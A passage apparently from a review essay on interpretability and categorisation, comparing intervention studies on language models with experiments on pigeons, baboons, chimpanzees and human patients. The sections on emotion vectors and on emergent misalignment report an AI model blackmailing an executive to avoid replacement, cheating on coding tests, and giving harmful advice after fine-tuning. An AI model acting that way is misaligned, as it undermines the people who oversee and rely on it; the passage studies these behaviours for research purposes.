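The choice of SAE made little difference on Gemma 2. On Gemma 3, results from the first set of SAEs would suggest that word features rarely matter, while results from the second would suggest that they usually do. Both rows use the same network, so this difference comes from the SAEs. A third family, LlamaScope, gave the highest shares, 96 to 98 per cent, but Cho and colleagues used it only on networks built on Llama, so the higher shares could come from the networks instead.

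The drops in the logits are evidence about the networks themselves. Subtracting a direction changes the network's own activations, so if the word becomes less likely, the network was using something along that direction, whichever SAE supplied it. The bridge feature's response to photographs is similar evidence, because no SAE could match one direction to both text and pictures if the network's activations for them had nothing in common. How many features respond to single words, how reliably they respond, and whether any of them represents reasoning depend much more on the SAE's design and training.

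## Intervening on neurons and features

A probe may detect a property that the network never uses, like the colour carried by the second unit of code 2 in the section on training. To establish that an activation has a causal role, a researcher has to change it while keeping the input the same and see whether the output changes.

Ablation and steering are interventions of this kind. A third, *activation patching*, replaces an activation with the value it has on a different input. Deciding where to intervene is hard because large language models can have more than a million neurons, and patching them one at a time on thousands of prompts would take billions of runs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once.

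### Attribution patching on two sums

The prompts "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" form a minimal pair. They have the same length and format, but one number differs, which changes the right answer from 101 to 102.

1. Run the network on both prompts and record each neuron's activation *z* at the last position before the answer.
2. Measure how strongly the network prefers the first answer to the second: L = logit(101) − logit(102).
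3. Use backpropagation, the procedure that tells training how to adjust each weight, to find how much L changes for a small change in each neuron's activation. This slope is the gradient, *g*.
4. Give each neuron the score (z on "86 + 15" − z on "86 + 16") × *g*.

Three invented neurons illustrate the scores:

| Neuron | 86 + 15 | 86 + 16 | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the changed digit and affects the answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
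| Responds to the changed digit but doesn't affect the answer | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Affects the answer but responds equally to both prompts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The score of 0.6 is the predicted shift in preference towards 101 if the network reads "86 + 16" but the first neuron keeps its activation from "86 + 15". This assumes that the effect is linear. If it levels off once the activation reaches 1, the real shift is only 0.2, so researchers need to confirm the highest scores by actually replacing activations.

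The neuron in the bottom row might detect the plus sign, and the network might be unable to add without that neuron. It still scores zero, because both prompts contain a plus sign. Attribution patching finds the neurons through which the *difference* between two prompts affects the answer, and these may be a small part of what the task needs. Ignoring what the prompts share also helps separate function from appearance, since a neuron that responds only to their shared format scores zero.

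### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this method to find out which tasks depend on the same neurons. (This is a different team from the Han and colleagues who compared deep and surface edits to questions.) They assembled 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a network of regions in the human brain:

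- Eight language tasks, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands".
- Twenty formal reasoning tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Nine physical reasoning tasks, such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- Nine social reasoning tasks, such as what someone wants or how they feel.

Most tasks had about a thousand minimal pairs. In one social task, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", and the answer changes from joyful to sad. The six language models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and came from four families. The researchers kept a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They added up each neuron's scores over the task and kept the top 0.1 per cent, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

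The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. With lists of 2,000 neurons, those averages correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Random lists of that length would share about two neurons, so even tasks from different domains share far more than expected by chance. This is partly because the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

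Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, and the clusters largely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.78.

Overlap between lists of scores only estimates shared causal role, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons. While a model worked on a problem from one task, they took the top neurons from a different task and set their activations to the values they would have on an alternative version of the problem. For example, if the neurons that matter for division also matter for "86 + 15", giving them their activations from "86 + 16" should push the model towards 102 instead of 101. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

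| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the headline loss of 25.9 points because it supplies 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain counts equally, the loss is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between damage inside and outside the domain was not statistically reliable.

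The effect also depends on what replaces the activations. Activations from the alternative problem contain information about the wrong answer, so they mislead the model as well as removing the original information. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried replacing each activation with its average over many texts. Accuracy then fell by only 1.8 to 8.0 points within a domain and by at most 1 point elsewhere. The effect was still larger within a domain, but most of the neurons that can push a model towards a wrong answer on a related task are not necessary for that task.

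### Do shared words explain the overlap?

The overlap might mostly reflect the wording of the prompts rather than the reasoning, since physical problems mention objects and materials while social problems mention people and feelings. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the clustering with four measures of the prompts' textual similarity.

| What the clustering used | Agreement with the four domains |
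|---|---|
| Overlap of neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT), which reflect the meaning of whole sentences | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe), averaged over each prompt | 0.36 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings | 0.04 |

None of the text measures came close to the neurons. The researchers also predicted the overlap for each pair of tasks from how similar their texts were and whether they shared a domain. Sharing a domain still improved the prediction with all four text measures, but its coefficient was 0.14 when they controlled for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Similar meaning therefore accounts for much more of the pattern than similar vocabulary does, and a better measure of meaning might reduce the domain coefficient further.

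Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both versions right in 77 per cent of language pairs but in only 3 to 9 per cent of reasoning pairs, which is below chance because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. It separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 can represent what words about people and objects mean, they conclude that the division between kinds of reasoning depends on being able to do the tasks.

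That conclusion is slightly too strong. If changing "won" to "lost" barely affects GPT-2's answer, attribution patching has little effect to trace, and the resulting lists may be mostly noise. Noisy lists would not cluster even if topic, rather than reasoning, organised the neurons in larger models. The comparison does show that the prompts and the method don't automatically produce the four domains.

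Better evidence comes from two results that shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain. Arithmetic problems in different formats used the same neurons, even though "132 − 129 =" and the same problem written in words share few, if any, tokens. Arithmetic also shared more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning.

Two other surface similarities, in prompt layout and in answer type, are harder to exclude. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks put two solved examples before the problem. Both prompts in a minimal pair have the same layout, but some neurons may carry an answer through this layout whatever the question is about. The text measures also compare only the prompts, not the answers. Since the researchers recorded activations just before the answer, neurons that promote numbers could make many arithmetic and coding tasks overlap. A stricter experiment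 would use the same layout and the same two answer words, such as "yes" and "no", in every domain.

### Preset domains and a strict threshold

Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance, based on brain research, but many of the individual tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. They also set the clustering procedure to find four groups. Four groups fit the neurons well, but another division might fit as well or better. For example, formal reasoning might split naturally into problems with numerical answers and problems without them.

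How separate the domains look also depends on how many neurons count as important:

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger lists overlap more by chance, which explains some of the fall in the ratio, though random lists of 5 per cent would overlap by less than 3 per cent. The interventions followed the same trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5 per cent of a domain's neurons lowered scores by 43.0 points in that domain and 16.6 points in the others, with each domain weighted equally. The division therefore remains with larger lists, but the 0.1 per cent threshold made it look sharper. "Modular" describes the neurons with the strongest effects, which are part of a larger population that many kinds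 of task share.

This is evidence that the models group whole tasks by causal role. It is weak evidence on whether they group individual problems by the method that solves them, since two arithmetic problems could share neurons and still have activations that are far apart.

### Lookalike digits that share neurons

The parts of a network that strongly affect its output don't always correspond to separate parts of the task. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured how much each hidden neuron contributed to accuracy on each digit. They disabled neurons in many combinations, because disabling one at a time can miss neurons that can substitute for each other.

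Suppose a network has two neurons, and its accuracy on the digit 4 is 90 per cent if at least one works and 10 per cent if neither does. Disabling only one neuron doesn't change the accuracy, so testing them one at a time could make both look useless. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages how much a neuron adds over every order in which the neurons could be switched on. Each neuron adds 80 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 40 points.

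Dixit and colleagues then correlated the contributions for every pair of digits. In a network with 50 hidden neurons, the correlation was strongest for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, and was also high for 3 and 8. A 4 and a 9 call for different answers, but the network depends on many of the same neurons to recognise them.

The network probably relies on many of the same neurons for 4s and 9s because it has to tell them apart. A handwritten 4 and 9 differ mainly in whether the loop at the top is closed, so a neuron that detects the gap helps with both answers. Recognizing a 1 doesn't depend on that distinction. The neurons are useful for the task because they respond to appearance, which is all that distinguishes one digit from another. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to the idea that interventions automatically reveal grouping by function, in the sense of task or use.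 Two inputs can share causally important parts of the network because they call for the same answer, or because the network would otherwise confuse them.

The amount of sharing also varied with the training procedure. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights relied mostly on a few neurons that served many digits. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 most important reduced accuracy to chance in those trained with the penalty, but only to 50 per cent in those trained without it. Networks that learn the same task can therefore divide it among their neurons quite differently.

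Dixit and colleagues used the same method to study Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight blocks called experts. They tested it on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. In the first six layers, mostly the same experts mattered for every task. In the later layers, the experts that mattered were still similar for tasks in the same domain but differed sharply between domains. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that deeper parts of a language model are more specialised. However, the domains also differ in appearance, since French sentences look very different from long multiplications.

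### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can also intervene on a direction across many neurons. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, body language, speech and circumstances.

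They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should have been clear. The vector for "desperate" is the average for the desperate stories minus the average over all the emotions. The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the effect of topic should largely cancel out. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral conversations.

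Banning the words did not remove every verbal cue, since frightened characters may still tremble in many of the stories. The researchers therefore tested the vectors on other texts. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and only the dose varied between versions. As it rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another, a user claims to feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The wording is cheerful in both cases, but the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The difference appeared only in the later layers and was largest just before the reply.

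Other prompts showed a similar change from wording to meaning. In early layers, the vector for an emotion responded to the emotion's name whether the sentence was about feeling it or *not* feeling it. By the late layers, the response to the negated sentences had dropped to nearly zero. Whether the vector follows words or situations therefore depends on the layer.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model in two tests. In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the coding test, it has to sum a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can, but it can cheat with a formula that works only for the lists in the test. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when the steering strength was 5 per cent of the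 typical activation size.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Changing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10 to +10 per cent raised the rate of cheating on seven impossible coding tasks from about 5 to about 70 per cent. The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the test too often. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

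Steering also changed which activities the model said it preferred. The researchers scored 64 activities on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Steering with "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with users' implausible beliefs, while steering away from them made it harsher.

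In one coding example, the model cheated while its reasoning remained composed, which suggests that the "desperate" vector does more than change the tone of the text, even though it directly promotes words such as "urgent" and "desperate". Whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant does not fully explain the effect either, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced it, but the outcome was equally bad, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so had nothing left to threaten with.

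When Sofroniew and colleagues call these emotions "functional", they mean that the vectors influence behaviour, which is a causal role. They don't claim that the model feels anything. The study is also good evidence about grouping, because the vector is active in situations that have few words in common, such as an eviction notice, a failing computer program and the threat of replacement, and it changes what the model does in some of them. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the *unsteered* blackmail the vector caused. Subtracting enough of a direction can push activations past their normal values, so a fall to zero doesn't mean that the vector caused all 22 per cent.

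### Bad advice in unrelated subjects

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, is another way to test what a model treats as alike. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in one subject at a time. The eight subjects included health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and each had 6,000 questions. GPT-4o itself generated the questions and the bad answers, along with good answers to the same questions for comparison.

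Training a model on bad advice about one subject led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The effect appeared with bad advice in every subject tested, but not with good advice. This is close to a crossed design, because the quality of the advice changed while the subject, and with it much of the vocabulary, stayed the same. The harmful answers depended on the quality of the advice.

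Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 2.1 million features:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 test questions and compared each feature's average activation.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each feature to see which ones made it give harmful answers.
4. They steered the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction to see whether the harmful answers stopped.

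This left ten features, which worked across several of the fine-tuned models. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In both cases, they limited the steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. The feature had also become more active after training on bad advice about cars, health or law, which have little in common on the surface.

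The researchers selected these features for their effect on harmful answers, so the effect itself is unsurprising. The more informative result is that a few features explain similar changes after very different training. Harmful advice on different subjects seems to be linked by the kind of character who would give it. Such characters would have appeared in the ordinary text GPT-4o was trained on before fine-tuning.

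Later work supports this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Steering with a single feature produced harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time. A search of a million web documents for the likely source of these features found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. If training kept a feature because it helped predict what villains say, then making an assistant give bad financial advice is part of the feature's causal role but not its selected function. The search results are consistent with that history but don't establish it.

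### Vectors that start a task

Emotion and persona vectors influence many tasks, while a *function vector* makes a model carry out a particular one. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) discovered these vectors in models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. After reading "hot: cold, up: down, big:", a language model will usually continue with "small" without being told to produce opposites. Todd and colleagues wanted to find the part of the activations that encodes this task.

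They looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. First they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "down", and the model could no longer work out the task reliably. Finally they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured

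effect of the head = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it).

In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest average effect over all the tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs. They added it to the activations at the last token of a new prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting only questions the model could answer after ten proper examples. The first three rows are averages over six tasks.

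| Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, opposites, "When I think of x, I usually" | 0.0% | 61.1% |

The vector cannot be a fixed step from one word to another. If adding it to "hot" gave "cold", adding it again to "cold" would move further in the same direction instead of returning to "hot". It also had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers. Both facts suggest that it triggers a computation that later layers carry out. The vector also worked in 20 other prompt layouts, reaching 40.0 per cent accuracy without examples, so they concluded that function vectors are robust to the form of the input.

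*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) complicates that conclusion. It reports that a concept's function vector from open-ended questions is nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. The vectors cause the model to do the task, but they group by format. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find attention heads whose activations stayed similar for the same concept across formats. The resulting *concept vectors* grouped by concept. They worked better than function vectors when the researchers took a vector from one format and applied it to another, but function vectors worked better when the format stayed the same.

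Two perpendicular vectors can start the same task if later layers respond to both. Suppose those layers produce an opposite whenever *p* + *q* is greater than 1, where *p* and *q* are the activations along two perpendicular directions. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both start the task, although their cosine similarity is zero. Intervening with either vector would succeed without revealing that the other also works.

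The difference in format may itself be functional, in the sense that it changes the task. An open-ended question about the opposite of "hot" calls for "cold", while a multiple-choice question may call for "B", so a vector that includes how to answer would likely differ between them. Todd and colleagues' new layouts changed the punctuation and introductory words but still required the model to produce the answer itself rather than a letter, so their result doesn't conflict with this one.

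*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors formed mainly at the colon just before an answer, and could not use them to make Gemma 3 models start a task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chose heads by how far their outputs on a task differed from their usual outputs. On one group of language tasks, this method and the original one shared only two of ten heads, yet vectors from both sets could transfer the task. A successful intervention may therefore identify just one of several sets of parts that would be sufficient.

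### Strong effects with surface triggers

Intervening on a feature shows what its activation causes but not what activates it, because the researcher sets the activation directly. Suppose a feature becomes active whenever a text contains the word "wait", and later layers respond by checking the previous step for mistakes. Adding the feature would make the model check its work, and removing it would make the model check less. But the feature would stay inactive if someone expressed the same doubt in other words. Many of the SAE features that seemed to represent reasoning also responded to inserted words, though nobody has shown that they cause checking.

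Testing both what activates a feature and what the feature does requires crossed inputs and an intervention, as in the physics experiment proposed in the section on probes. After finding a direction for the law, the researcher could take a pulley problem and replace the activation along that direction with the value from a spring problem that needs the other law. If the direction represents the law, the model should start to apply the other law while still writing about the pulley. If the solution starts to mention a spring, the direction also represents the object. Measuring only whether the answer becomes wrong would not distinguish these cases.

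Strong steering can push activations to values that no ordinary text produces, and later layers may respond in ways that never occur in normal use. Patching with activations from a real input reduces this risk, but the combination may still be unnatural, because one part of the network then has activations for "86 + 15" while the parts around it have activations for "86 + 16".

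## How animals and people categorise

Natural selection and reward act on what an animal does, and an animal can act correctly by following looks wherever looks are a good guide. Psychologists call this *perceptual generalisation*, in which an animal learns a response to one thing and extends it to others that resemble it. An animal that mistakes a poisonous berry for an edible one may not live to breed, but it can avoid the mistake by appearance alone if the two berries look different. The risk of such mistakes therefore doesn't show that evolved minds group things by function, and the argument about training has the same gap.

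### How far resemblance takes a pigeon

*Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) reviews experiments in which pigeons sorted photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking one of four keys. After training on ten pictures of each, the birds got 81 per cent of the old pictures and 64 per cent of new ones right. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

Resemblance probably explains most of this. In a later experiment, some pigeons had to learn groups that mixed cats, flowers, cars and chairs in equal numbers. After about 40 days they were right 44 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for pigeons whose groups each contained one kind of picture. If all the pictures had looked equally different from one another to the birds, both tasks should have been equally hard. Another test assigned half the cats to one key and half to a second, and split another kind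 of picture between the other two keys. The pigeons confused pictures of the same kind in 56 per cent of their errors, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance, although the reward gave them no reason to treat one cat like another.

So an animal's success with new examples is weak evidence of grouping by function unless the new examples look different from the old ones.

### Baboons sorting food

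In *Functional categorization of objects and of their pictures in baboons*, Bovet and Vauclair (1998) trained four baboons to respond differently to one food and one object that was not food. The baboons then quickly and correctly sorted 80 other objects, half of them food. A single food can't teach an animal the range of colours and shapes that foods have, so the baboons must have known most of the category already. Resemblance to all the foods they had eaten before therefore explains the result better than resemblance to the training food. Smell could also have helped, since the objects were real.

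Bovet and Vauclair retrained two of the baboons on pictures, which removed smell as a cue. Both then sorted cut-out photographs of the earlier objects well, but only one managed with photographs that included a background. It is unclear what the animals took the pictures to be. *Behavioural responses to photographs by pictorially naive baboons* (2008) describes 55 baboons that had never seen a picture and had learned to take a slice of banana instead of a pebble. They preferred a photograph of banana to a pebble, but could tell it from a real slice when they saw both. The photograph is a lookalike in the same sense as a cow mug, with the appearance of food but not its use, and its appearance was often enough to make the baboons eat it.

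A later experiment is harder to explain by appearance. In *Judgement of conceptual identity in monkeys*, Bovet and Vauclair (2001) report that baboons first judged whether two objects were perceptually the same or different, then had to apply "same" and "different" to categories they had already learned. An apple and a piece of bread would now be the same because both are food, while an apple and a padlock would be different. The baboon can't get the right answer from how alike the two objects look, so it has to compare something that each object evokes. This could still be quite simple, such as an urge to eat.

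Resemblance and function can also work together. Santos, Hauser and Spelke (2001), in *Recognition and categorization of biologically significant objects by rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, tested how monkeys extend what they learn about one new food to other objects. The monkeys relied on colour more than shape, which makes sense because biting a fruit changes its shape but not what it is made of. Human adults and young children also judge foods mainly by colour and texture, and tools mainly by shape. Shutts, Condry and colleagues (2009), in *Core Knowledge and its Limits*, ran seven experiments on the origin of this difference. Adult rhesus monkeys again relied on colour, but human infants of eight or nine months showed no such preference for food and generalised in the same way for foods and tools. The monkeys, children and adults grouped objects by appearance, but how they used the objects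 seems to have determined which features mattered.

### Chimpanzees sorting symbols

The best way to rule out resemblance is to remove it from the stimuli. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980), in *Reference*, worked with three chimpanzees, Sherman, Austin and Lana, that had learned *lexigrams*, geometric patterns that stand for words. The chimpanzees learned to label three foods with a lexigram for "food" and three inedible objects with one for "tool". The researchers then showed them only the lexigrams for other foods and tools. They ran the tests blind so that nobody could give away the answer, and used the first trial with each item, before reward could teach the animal anything about it.

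Rumbaugh, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (2010) report in *The Foundations of Primate Intelligence and Language Skills* that Sherman and Austin made one error between them on 16 new lexigrams. Even if they made only 16 choices in total, they would do this well by guessing about once in 3,900 attempts. Lexigrams for two foods look no more alike than lexigrams for a food and a tool, so perceptual generalisation between symbols can't explain the result.

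Lana failed, although she could build lexigram sentences to get food, music and films. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that an ape can use symbols much as people do without understanding that they represent anything. Because one of the three chimpanzees failed, the experiment shows what chimpanzees with a particular upbringing can do rather than how chimpanzees usually sort things.

Epstein (1982), in *"Representation" in the Chimpanzee*, argued that ordinary conditioning explains the result more simply. For example, a lexigram often paired with food might come to evoke part of the reaction to food, and the chimpanzee might learn to choose "food" whenever it has that reaction. This would undermine the claim that Sherman and Austin understood symbols, but not the claim that they grouped by use, because the shared reaction would come from eating the foods and not from how they look.

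Apes that know many symbols still mix them up partly by appearance. *Mental representation of symbols as revealed by vocabulary errors in two bonobos* (Lyn, 2007) analysed more than ten years of vocabulary tests. When the bonobos chose a wrong item, it was more likely to look like the right one, sound like it or often occur with it.

### Groups that share only an answer

Pigeons can also group stimuli that have nothing in common except what they call for. Zentall and colleagues describe an experiment with three stages:

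1. The pigeon sees a red light or vertical lines and has to choose a circle. After a green light or horizontal lines, it has to choose a dot.
2. The pigeon learns new answers for the colours only: blue after red, and white after green.
3. The pigeon sees the lines again, with blue and white as the choices.

Most of the pigeons treated the lines as they had learned to treat the matching colours, choosing blue after vertical lines even though they had never learned to do so. In a related experiment, pigeons took longer to learn different responses to two stimuli if those stimuli had previously had the same correct response. These are task categories in the strict sense. The second result looks like the merging that weight decay favours in a network, since the pigeons found it harder to learn a distinction that the earlier task had not required.

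The mechanism could be simple. If vertical lines make the pigeon anticipate the circle, and stage 2 has linked that anticipation with blue, the pigeon will choose blue.

In another of the reviewed findings, pigeons had to remember whether they had just received food. Their accuracy after food dropped quickly with a delay, often below chance, while their accuracy after no food stayed high. The usual interpretation is that they remember only the food and choose "no food" by default. The chimpanzees Sherman and Austin could have done something similar, treating food as the only real category and choosing "tool" for everything else. Having them categorise lexigrams for things that are neither food nor tools would test this.

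### Vervet alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls* (1980), Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recordings of the calls from hidden loudspeakers when no predator was around. The monkeys ran into trees after leopard alarms, looked up after eagle alarms and looked down after snake alarms. The researchers also varied the length and loudness of the calls, in case the monkeys were reacting to how frightened the caller sounded, but the type of call still determined the response.

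The monkeys responded to recordings, so the sight of a predator cannot have caused their responses, and an eagle alarm does not sound like an eagle. But a monkey could learn one response to each of three sounds without grouping anything by function. The triggers of the calls are more informative. Adults called mainly at leopards, martial eagles and pythons, while infants gave leopard alarms to various mammals, eagle alarms to many birds, and snake alarms to snakelike objects.

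Infant vervets' mistakes follow appearance, and with age the monkeys narrow these broad groups down to the dangerous species. This is a change towards function, but adults could still be recognising a martial eagle by its look, and field observations cannot separate its look from its danger. Wegdell, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2019) came closer to separating them by flying a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, in Senegal. The monkeys gave calls very similar to the vervets' eagle alarms. A drone had never hurt them, so they were presumably responding to the look or sound of something large overhead. But most dangers from above require the same escape, so "large thing overhead" may be a useful category as well as a visual one.

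### Categories people make for a purpose

The clearest human cases of grouping by function are categories that people invent when they need them. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied examples such as things to take from a burning house. This category includes children, pets, jewellery and photograph albums, which don't look alike and aren't the same kind of thing.

People agree that some members of an ad hoc category, such as things to save from a fire, are better examples than others, and the differences are just as marked as in ordinary categories like fruit. But ad hoc categories are much less established in memory. Their names bring members to mind less readily, and the members do not readily suggest the category. Someone who sees a dog next to a jewellery box is unlikely to think of fires. People can group things by purpose, but many such groups exist only while someone has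 the purpose in mind.

When adults sort objects without a stated purpose, they often group them by theme. A thematic group contains things that belong to the same situation, such as a dog and its lead. The lead is for controlling the dog, so function helps explain the connection, but the two don't have the same use. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) had 81 adults sort 140 to 150 familiar objects, and 80 of the adults sorted more by theme than by kind. A network that placed toothbrushes near toothpaste would resemble these adults, but it wouldn't need to group objects by shared use to do so.

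### Children, names and shape

Young children rely heavily on shape when they learn which objects a word refers to. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name, and asked which other objects had the same name. The other objects differed from the first in shape, size or texture. All three groups relied on shape more than on size or texture.

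The preference for shape grew stronger with age, especially between early childhood and adulthood, so it isn't an error that children outgrow. It was much weaker when Landau and colleagues asked young children to put together things that go together, without using a name. They concluded that the preference comes from learning language and not from how children see objects in general.

The objects in that study had no use, so function could not compete with shape. In a later study, *Object Shape, Object Function, and Object Name* (1998), the same researchers told participants what the objects were for. Adults then took function into account when they extended the names to new objects, but young children mostly kept to shape. Kemler Nelson and colleagues got a different result in *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts by Their Functions* (2000). The children in their study tried out objects whose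 construction made it clear how they worked. They tended to extend a name to objects that worked the same way, even when these looked less similar. The two findings are compatible if two-year-olds can use function when they understand how an object's parts produce it, and fall back on shape when an adult has only told them the function.

Shape is usually a good clue to function. Rosch (1976) found that categories at the level of everyday names, such as "chair", are the broadest ones whose members have similar shapes and call for similar movements. People sit down on most chairs in much the same way, but no single movement is common to all furniture. Children also name categories at this level first, so a child who goes by shape will get most everyday uses right.

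### Patients who lose one kind of knowledge

Brain damage can show which kinds of knowledge depend on the same tissue, much as ablation does for a network. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes four patients who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, an infection that often destroys parts of the temporal lobes. One, J.B.R., could identify 90 per cent of pictures of non-living things but only 6 per cent of living things. Another, S.B.Y., identified 75 per cent of the non-living things and none of the living ones. Other patients have the opposite problem, so the difference can't simply be due to living things being harder for everyone to identify.

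J.B.R. also had trouble with foods, musical instruments, gemstones and fabrics, and could still name parts of the body, so a division by kind does not fully explain the pattern. Warrington and Shallice suggested that the division was between types of information, an idea known as the *sensory-functional* account. People tell animals apart mainly by how they look, and tools mainly by what they are for. Damage to visual knowledge would then affect animals most, and also gemstones, which differ mainly in appearance.

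Farah and McClelland (1991) turned this idea into a working network in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. To decide how much visual and functional information to include, they asked people to mark words in dictionary definitions that described what a thing looks like, or what it does or is for. Visual words outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things and by 1.4 to 1 for non-living things. Their network learned to link the names and pictures of 20 things through a store of 60 visual and 20 functional units. The first two rows of the table give the average number of units that represented each thing. The other rows give the calculated share of that representation that two kinds of damage would remove.

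| | Living thing | Non-living thing |
|---|---|---|
| Visual units | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Functional units | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Share lost if two thirds of the visual units go | 59% | 39% |
| Share lost if all the functional units go | 12% | 42% |

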